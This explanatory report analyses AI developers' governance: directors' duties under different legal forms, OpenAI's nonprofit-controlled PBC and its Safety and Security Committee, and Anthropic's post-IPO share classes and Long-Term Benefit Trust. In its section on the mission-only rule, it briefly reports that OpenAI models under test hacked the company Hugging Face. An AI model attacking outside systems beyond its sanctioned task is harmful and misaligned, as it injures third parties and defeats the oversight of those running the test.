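Suppose a developer's new model fails an internal safety test three weeks before a rival's launch. Fixing it will take two months, so the directors must either release the model as it is or let the rival launch first. The developer's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. No statute, contract or published safety policy requires the model to pass the test, so only the directors' duties matter.

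Under every legal form, the directors must find out what the test showed before they decide, and they may not mislead investors about how they weigh safety against money, but their other duties differ by form.

| Legal form | Directors must | Directors may | Directors may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Aim at value for stockholders | Delay, if they think an accident would cost more than lost sales; or release | Delay purely for humanity's sake, at stockholders' permanent expense |
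| Nonprofit | Choose what they believe best serves the mission | Delay at any financial cost; or release, if they believe that serves humanity better | Release for the sake of somebody's private gain |
| Capped-profit company (OpenAI's 2019 terms) | Put the mission ahead of investors' returns | Delay, even if investors lose everything; or release for the mission's sake | Release because investors want their returns, or vote on a conflict between those returns and the mission while holding a stake |
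| PBC | Balance stockholders, affected people and the stated benefit | Delay openly for the public's sake; or release after weighing the risk | Ignore any of the three interests, or make a choice no sensible person would approve |

Directors can go ahead with a release under all four forms if they sincerely believe it will do more good than harm, whether or not they are right. They might think the fault is minor, or that the rival's model is more dangerous and would otherwise take the whole market.

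If directors believe that the release would be profitable but bad for humanity on balance, their duties depend on the company's legal form. Directors of the nonprofit and the capped-profit company must hold the model back. Directors of the PBC may hold it back or decide that the gain to stockholders outweighs the harm. Directors of the ordinary corporation may delay the release if they can connect the delay to the company's long-term value. They may also release the model for profit, if the release is lawful, without breaching any duty to stockholders.

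If the delay would also bankrupt the developer, the ordinary corporation's directors would struggle to justify it, because the company would have no long-term value left to protect. The PBC's directors could defend it better by arguing that the danger to the public outweighed the loss of the stockholders' whole investment. The nonprofit's directors could let the laboratory close if they believed that this best served the nonprofit's purpose. The capped-profit company's investors would have signed a warning that they might lose their whole investment.

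Such a board might still give way. Weiss points out that investors and suppliers of computing power can put heavy pressure on directors who have no financial interest in the company, if the alternative is for it to fail. The directors could tell themselves that a bankrupt laboratory cannot help humanity, and it would be hard to prove in court that they did not believe it.

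## What binds OpenAI since its 2025 restructuring?

OpenAI now combines two of these legal forms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a PBC called OpenAI Group. OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Most of the rules that bind the company today are conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set for allowing the recapitalization.

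### How the plan changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have hired its own staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain points out that this would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their influence over the business.

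Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, when news of the plan emerged. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. Not For Private Gain and other campaigners wrote to both attorneys general to oppose the plan. The consumer group Public Citizen objected to a later version, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

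In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that the board had decided this "after serious deliberation" and after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Jennings's version is easier to believe, because OpenAI had a strong financial reason to end the nonprofit's control. Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter, reported that OpenAI had told Bonta that many potential investors declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role.

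The attorneys general spent five more months negotiating the details and signed off in late October. The table, based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows what OpenAI kept and gave up.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's powers | Appoints PBC directors, can remove them, and approves safety and security decisions |
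| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | None | None |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit's loss of the right to govern AGI has attracted less attention than the loss of the profit caps. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now extend to AGI. Under the old terms they did not, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell AGI.

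### The Foundation's stake

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's tax filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

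Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's shares at close to $200 billion by September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* valued the whole company at $852 billion that June, which would make a 26% stake worth about $222 billion. The Foundation's percentage has therefore probably fallen as OpenAI issued new shares to investors.

Whether the Foundation got a fair price for giving up the profit caps depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Using an economist's estimate of what AGI might be worth, Obsolete calculated that OpenAI could reach a value of $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, most of that would have gone to the nonprofit, whereas the Foundation's new 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. At more modest valuations, the new stake could easily be worth more than the old one, because profits would not have reached the caps. Altman defended the change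 by arguing that caps made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI has not published the old caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders cannot calculate the valuation at which the old and new arrangements would be worth the same to the Foundation.

The warrant gives the Foundation extra shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar incentive on a larger scale. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 1%, a $200 billion stake would lose $2 billion that the Foundation could have spent on medical research.

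### Who controls the PBC's board?

The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, the California Attorney General's memorandum gives it the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors. The memorandum also gives it the power to remove them, but does not call that power "sole". Obsolete reported that the Foundation alone could appoint and remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate that stockholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

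This power is hard to use at present. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Stockholders could still threaten a vote to pressure a director they considered too cautious.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company or its main assets, change its governance guidelines, or create new shares with votes in director elections. These protections are strong against outsiders, but they do not protect the mission from the Foundation's own board, which could give up the Class N shares and, with them, most of the Foundation's control. That would probably count as a change of control, so the Foundation would have to give Bonta's office 21 days' notice. The office could hire experts at the Foundation's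 expense to study the plan, and could go to court if it objected.

The memorandum also requires members of a Foundation board committee to be available to meet Bonta's staff twice a year, and senior PBC staff to be available every quarter. Neither side has published anything about these meetings. The meetings may still matter, because Bonta agreed not to oppose the recapitalization only on condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts. If a meeting revealed that it had left some out, he could argue that his promise no longer held.

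In Delaware, Jennings issued a statement of no objection in return for nearly the same commitments. One difference is that OpenAI must notify California, but not Delaware, if it wants to move its headquarters out of California.

### How far does the mission-only rule reach?

The memorandum applies the mission-only rule to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On those issues, the PBC's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", which is accurate only for the people and subjects the rule covers.

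The rule covers directors, but executives, engineers and security staff make most of OpenAI's safety decisions. It affects those decisions only through the policies that directors set and the decisions that they review. In June 2026, for example, employees decided that they did not need to stop a test, and the OpenAI models being tested went on to hack the AI company Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain cites this incident when it rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule. But the rule limits the reasons that directors may act on, and directors can make a careless decision without considering profit. To show a breach, Bonta would need evidence, such as minutes or emails, that directors had weighed money in a safety decision. The incident is better evidence of poor oversight, which falls under directors' separate duty of care.

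The memorandum also does not define a safety or security issue. It comes closest in describing the SSC's work, which covers safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". That description clearly includes training, testing and releasing a model, but probably not lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain regrets that the attorneys general did not extend the rule to such lobbying. The group has also asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could be a safety issue, a commercial one or both.

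Commercial decisions can also shape later safety decisions. Suppose OpenAI signs a contract that promises a customer a new model by June. The directors may treat the contract as ordinary business and weigh the revenue. If the model fails a safety test in May, they are allowed to consider only the mission, but the company now faces a penalty for delivering late. A director could not oppose a delay on the grounds that stockholders would lose money, but could argue that OpenAI needs the customer's money to pursue its mission. The rule does not clearly forbid that argument.

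The Foundation's wealth raises a similar difficulty. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, directors should not count its financial gains in a safety decision. Yet its money pays for grants that further the mission, so a director could describe the same gains as a benefit to humanity. The attorneys general could reasonably argue that the rule would mean little if directors could count a stockholder's profits by relabeling them, but the text does not settle the question.

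#### Who decides what counts as safety?

No clause gives anyone final authority to decide whether a question concerns safety. In practice OpenAI's managers make the first judgement, since they choose what to bring to the board or the SSC. The PBC's directors can overrule them. The SSC can also bring a question under the rule by taking it up itself, because the rule covers all of the committee's decisions.

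The SSC can consider only matters it learns about. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives the same information as the PBC's directors, including any additional information on safety. But these rights do not help him if managers decide a matter without telling the directors.

The unpublished contract that gives the SSC its approval right may define the scope of that right more precisely, and Attorney General Bonta's office is entitled to a copy. If the PBC insisted that a decision was purely commercial and the SSC disagreed, the Foundation could threaten to replace the PBC's directors, although most of them also sit on the Foundation's own board. Otherwise, Bonta could ask the court in San Francisco to decide.

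The PBC could not delete the mission-only rule without the Foundation's approval, because the rule is in the same article of its certificate as the mission. But the list of changes that require 21 days' notice does not mention the rule by name, so Bonta might learn of its deletion only afterwards. He could then argue in court that OpenAI had broken the clause of the memorandum that requires the rule.

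### Has the SSC used its power to stop a release?

The best public evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed a release on many other occasions. He also said the company had not pushed back.

This testimony counts in OpenAI's favour because it shows that the SSC has delayed products the company wanted to sell. It leaves out when the delays happened, how long they lasted and what worried the committee. The SSC received its present authority in September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the recapitalization. Kolter described delays, and no public record shows the committee permanently blocking a model. The lack of pushback from managers could mean that they respect the committee's authority, or that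 the committee has never asked for a major sacrifice.

The wording of the SSC's power may also limit what it can do. The SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". But the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing, and halting a release does not stop the testing of an unreleased model. The SSC also oversees model development, so it could argue that its power extends to stopping a training run or a dangerous test. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that halting a release is the most the clause allows.

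OpenAI's safety procedures do not yet reflect the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain notes that the company last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. That version does not mention the PBC or the SSC's right to stop a deployment. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

#### Does the committee have enough staff?

The SSC consists of part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the SSC had its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive, although it had recruited people to run its grant programmes.

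The memorandum obliges the PBC to lend the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably requests. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which another group of critics published in October 2026, claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. The memorandum contains no such requirement, so an SSC without staff would not by itself break the agreement. But the Foundation could not blame the PBC for the shortage, because it has the right to insist on more.

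Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may have given the reason when he testified at the same trial as Kolter. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This fairly describes who does the daily work, since nobody expects the Foundation to train or test models. But it conflicts with the agreements on who is responsible, because they give the Foundation the final check on safety.

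In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could give the SSC an account to compare with the company's own, but these organisations do not replace staff who work for the committee and can follow up its questions.

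### The same people on both boards

In June 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure that the mission and commercial success advanced together. One advantage of the overlap is that directors who run the business know what it is doing, whereas a separate nonprofit board would depend on reports from managers. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the overlap is less worrying because directors acting for the Foundation owe a legal duty to the mission, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

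The Foundation's main power is to replace the PBC's directors, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to use that power against themselves. The attorneys general addressed this by requiring that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to that position on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum, done at the last minute. The criticism that OpenAI did only the minimum is stronger than the one about timing, since OpenAI complied in good time. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a financial company, to both boards. The three appointments brought the Foundation's board from eight people to eleven, and the number who sit on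 both boards from seven to nine.

The California memorandum also refers to a "current" director who will serve only on the Foundation's board. One could read this as a promise that someone already on both boards would leave the PBC's, and OpenAI's website said a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Christiano was instead a new director. Delaware's summary requires only two directors who do not sit on the PBC's board, which his appointment satisfies, and even the critics' report card accepts that OpenAI met the requirement. Under the stricter reading, eight directors would now sit on both boards instead of nine.

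#### Directors' other business interests

A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The PBC's board decides whether a director meets the second condition. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI can easily claim an independent majority.

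Critics think that the board has judged its members too kindly. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers of OpenAI to appear on its website. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists bigger interests, many of which came to light in the Musk lawsuit:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the recapitalization. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras.
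- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company from which OpenAI has discussed buying power.
- Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings alone do not prove self-dealing, because they do not show that these directors voted on the deals or that OpenAI paid too much. But they give directors a private reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. A director who owns part of a chipmaker, for example, gains when OpenAI trains more models and loses when the SSC slows it down.

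The mission-only rule forbids directors to act on a financial interest in a safety decision, but it does not require them to sell their shares or recuse themselves. It also does not apply to buying chips or electricity, which falls under OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not published the details of that policy. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

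When Bonta approved the recapitalization, he said the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His office announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. The public has had less information than his office. OpenAI's first annual report on its progress towards the mission was due in the autumn and had not yet appeared by September.

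### What would change if OpenAI went public?

ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary documents in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO). The filing is confidential, so the public cannot check how it describes the Foundation's powers.

In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public and citing OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, according to Stan's *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (2026). If that was the real reason, the company put off a very large sale of shares for the sake of its mission. There may also have been a commercial reason. By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according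 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

An IPO would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation would still appoint the board through its Class N shares, and the PBC could not sell the public shares that carry a vote on new directors unless the Foundation agreed. OpenAI would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice of an IPO only if it also changed the mission, the control of the company or the Class N rights, because an IPO is not itself on the list of events that require notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the SSC's contract would survive a listing.

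However, each sale of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage stake and its ability to protect a director whom other stockholders want to remove. If its stake fell to 15%, a removal would need the support of about 78% of the other shares, down from 90% at the time of the recapitalization. If the shares were publicly traded, a decision by the SSC to hold back a major model could also lower their price within minutes. The directors would have to ignore that fall when deciding whether to release the model, even though it would make the Foundation and many of OpenAI's employees poorer.

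If OpenAI listed its shares, anyone who read its filings would learn more about the board's conflicts of interest than the restructuring agreements oblige it to reveal. US rules require a public company to disclose significant transactions with its directors and executives, and to identify which directors it considers independent.

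## What binds Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded?

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that 1.127 billion shares had sold at $83 each. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic has never been a charity, so its listing did not depend on conditions like those that California and Delaware set for OpenAI's recapitalization. Its directors are not bound by anything like OpenAI's mission-only rule, and on safety, as on everything else, they have only a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance interests. Since that duty permits very different decisions, whether Anthropic keeps to its mission depends mostly on who chooses the directors.

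### Who holds which votes?

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Two of them consist of a single share each, and three carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders decide | Claim on profits? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | No end date |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own, the Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No | After fewer than three founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
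| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No | An employee who joins a rival loses it |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |

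These terms come from Anthropic's registration statement and two accounts of it, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors and settles most other questions that come before stockholders. The trust has no part in that vote. It chooses four other directors, and the founders have no vote on those seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), one of the four needs additional approval, so the trust may not be entirely free to choose that director.

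The founders control far more of the company than they own. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, and the Class F share would let them keep their majority even if they gave away 98%.

This control is new. Before the registration statement became public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan would give Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time. Private investors also lost the right to elect a director. Just before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026). The vote attached to the Class F share now decides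 every seat that the trust does not fill.

### Who are the trustees?

The trust has five seats, and four were filled when Anthropic went public. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. They hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Bernanke joined in July.

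Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and can renew one another's one-year terms without limit. Before an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Advance notice gives her time to object but no veto. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption.

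The trust's membership has changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined the trust, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg named in October. Bernanke and Stubbs both joined within six months of the listing. Trustees this new will probably rely on management to understand the company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." None of its four members made a career in AI safety research, which supports his description. One could reply that their main job is to pick directors, which takes independence and good judgement more than technical knowledge. That reply is weaker when the question is whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

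The trustees do not decide such questions themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and can change the directors. Under the certificate in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes that this was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

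### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust's powers have never been absolute. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, there were three ways to change it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
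- A supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority they needed would grow over time.

The last of these gave investors a failsafe against trustees who went too far. It also led critics to ask, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, whether a body that stockholders could overrule had any real power. Outsiders could not settle the question because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. In September 2026 the certificate still contained no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any override had to be in the unpublished agreement.

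On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal's Theo Francis wrote that the trust was opaque and its rules undisclosed (published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement, which answered much of that complaint.

Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Under a supermajority rule, neither the founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, nor the other general voters, with 49.9%, could do so alone. The founders need the employees' support because Class E gives employees a say on specified protections.

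The failsafe began as a protection for investors, who might have used it if the trustees sacrificed too much profit. Since 2023, control of it has therefore passed to Anthropic's founders and employees. They may care more about the mission than an outside investor would, but the trust exists to check their decisions. Many also own stock, which gives them a financial interest in the outcome.

### Who would win a dispute?

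#### Public shareholders want faster releases

If holders of 90% of the Class A votes wanted Anthropic to release its models sooner, they couldn't order it to, because executives and the board decide when to release models. They could vote on three directors and on shareholder proposals, but Class A shares carry only 49.9% of the general vote, so these holders would have about 45%. The founders would outvote them with a single share. Anthropic tells buyers in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

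The one exception is that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The shareholders in this example would then win easily. When all seven founders vote yes or no, one side always has at least four, so a deadlock would require an abstention or a departure. If one founder left, a three-three split would leave the decision to the Class A holders.

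Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares. A falling share price makes employees poorer, and their votes matter in a dispute with the trust.

#### The trustees want a delay and the founders disagree

The trustees would have to persuade their four directors to support a delay, or replace those who refused. If all four agreed, they would outvote the other three. But these directors do not take instructions from the trust. They owe their duties to the company and must weigh the competing interests themselves, so one could listen to the trustees and still vote for release. Replacing a director also takes time, which the trustees may not have if a launch is days away.

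If the board did order a delay and the founders opposed it, the employees would decide the outcome, provided the dispute lasted long enough to reach a vote. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could overrule the trust if the employees backed them. Otherwise, the trust's directors would keep their majority and the delay would stand.

OpenAI's employees had no such formal power in November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that Altman returned within days after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Anthropic's rules in effect formalize the role that OpenAI's employees played. That may make a revolt less chaotic, and it gives the trustees a reason to explain their decisions to staff before they act. But employees with valuable shares could also decide whether a costly delay goes ahead.

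The trust can lose its board majority through vacancies, without any vote. Jay Kreps resigned from one of its four seats in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. During those months the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats, and the certificate allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie. If the board had split over a release, with the trust's directors on one side, the founders would have won.

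#### Most of the founders have left

If four of the seven founders left, the remaining three would still direct 50.1% of the general vote, and any two of them would form a majority. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the ways a founder can lose membership: quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. It also mentions successors, who count towards the minimum, so the arrangement could outlast the original group.

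Once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, their extra votes start to pass to ordinary shareholders. The board then divides into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, so that shareholders cannot replace all their directors in one year. The trust keeps its majority because Class T has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

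Ordinary shareholders might also take over the founders' role in overruling the trust, which would give investors back some of the protection they had in 2023. Dario Amodei could keep some influence too. Rijo found that two charities have given Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. Those votes hardly matter while the Class F share decides the result, but they could matter in a close election after it ends.

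### What did investors agree to?

Anthropic warns buyers in its filing that its governance could lead it to act against their financial interests, whether "short-, medium-, or long-term", and that their shares could lose value as a result. The mention of long-term interests is unusual, because directors of an ordinary corporation defend caution by arguing that it will eventually pay off. Anthropic has told its stockholders that it may never do so. Buyers who later object to a costly delay will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned.

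The warning resembles OpenAI's advice to early investors to think of their money as a donation. But OpenAI's old agreements required the company to put its mission ahead of investors' returns, while Anthropic's investors have accepted only that the company may do so.

The filing and the founders' letter in the prospectus give some examples of restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It has chosen not to build image and video generators, and it promises to keep advertising out of its Claude models. The founders also reserve the option to move more slowly for safety, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage.

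The Mythos decision is the best evidence of a sacrifice for safety, because Anthropic had a finished product that it could have sold more widely. The other examples are harder to interpret. Anthropic says that forgoing image and video models freed computing power for research and safety, but a company short of chips might have done the same to concentrate on its most profitable products. Forgoing advertisements can also attract paying customers. The founders have promised to keep the option of moving more slowly, but they could honour that promise without ever using the option.

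Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He thinks Anthropic did this to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also notes that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Anthropic has therefore told investors both that it might sacrifice profit for safety and that its business depends on keeping up in the kind of AI development that worries safety researchers most.

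### A shield for the mission or for the founders?

The argument for the structure is that stock market investors are impatient, while AI safety may require patience. Popular AI criticizes how few people hold power but accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns. The structure also makes a hostile takeover very difficult, which matters to Anthropic because it has long worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands.

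Supporters can add that investors have often done well under founder control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the success. The figures also don't measure whether founders with control are more careful, only how well their investors did.

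Critics reply that shielding the company from the market also shields it from accountability. In Vonk's view, the design leaves seven founders and five trustees to decide what happens to a system that millions of people rely on, with governments as the only remaining check. In the filing, the founders defend the design by saying that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true now, but the Class F share does not require it to remain true.

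Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School make a broader objection in a paper summarised in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026). They worry that a company's "mission guardians", whom investors cannot hold to account, will overreach and damage both the mission and the business. Most critics fear instead that these guardians will give in to investors.

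Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board, which largely chose its own members, would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, several US state pension funds sold their Unilever investments, and Fried and Reiter link the affair to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever then transferred the rights needed to keep selling there, so the boycott also failed. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's firing, which endangered OpenAI's business. Most of the board left, and several safety researchers followed later.

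Another possible lesson from these cases is that guardians with too little power do harm when they act, in which case weakening them further would not help. In both, the guardians lost because someone else controlled what they needed. Unilever held the rights to the product, and OpenAI's staff could leave.

Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic less risky for investors than OpenAI because a supermajority of investors could remove its trustees, a power they call a "kill switch". They recognised that this also made the trustees less effective on safety. But they wrote before the listing, and public investors can no longer use the kill switch without the founders. By Fried and Reiter's reasoning, Anthropic's investors now face more risk than the paper suggests. The trustees are now better protected from public investors, but the listing has not made them any safer from company insiders.

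Another criticism is that the trust has never shown it will act independently. Its visible work consists of appointments and a closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress towards five goals. Anthropic plans to publish this report every year, which is more than Delaware requires, and the commentary gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree in public. But appointments that management welcomes don't show what the trustees would do if management objected. Their public silence could mean they settle disagreements privately or have had none. They also left a board seat empty for months, which counts against them because filling seats is their main power.

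Anthropic described the trust in 2023 as "a kind of modest experiment". Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed the filing with the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance. The experiment is larger now that public investors have paid more than $90 billion for shares in the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure.

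Some of that pressure comes from contracts with suppliers, including Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic in stock that cannot vote on general matters. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Broadcom's agreement to finance Anthropic's chip rent raises the interest rate on new notes from 9% to 13% while a breach lasts. A long delay to a major model could therefore make funding harder to get or more expensive, even if every director and trustee supported the delay.

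Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale alongside it, enough to cover those payments without new revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford to hold back a model for a year or so, but it can meet its longer-term commitments only by selling a great deal more AI.

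## Who can enforce a purpose, and what have courts decided?

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but some of them can sue its directors. Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders who claim that a PBC's directors failed to balance its three interests must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

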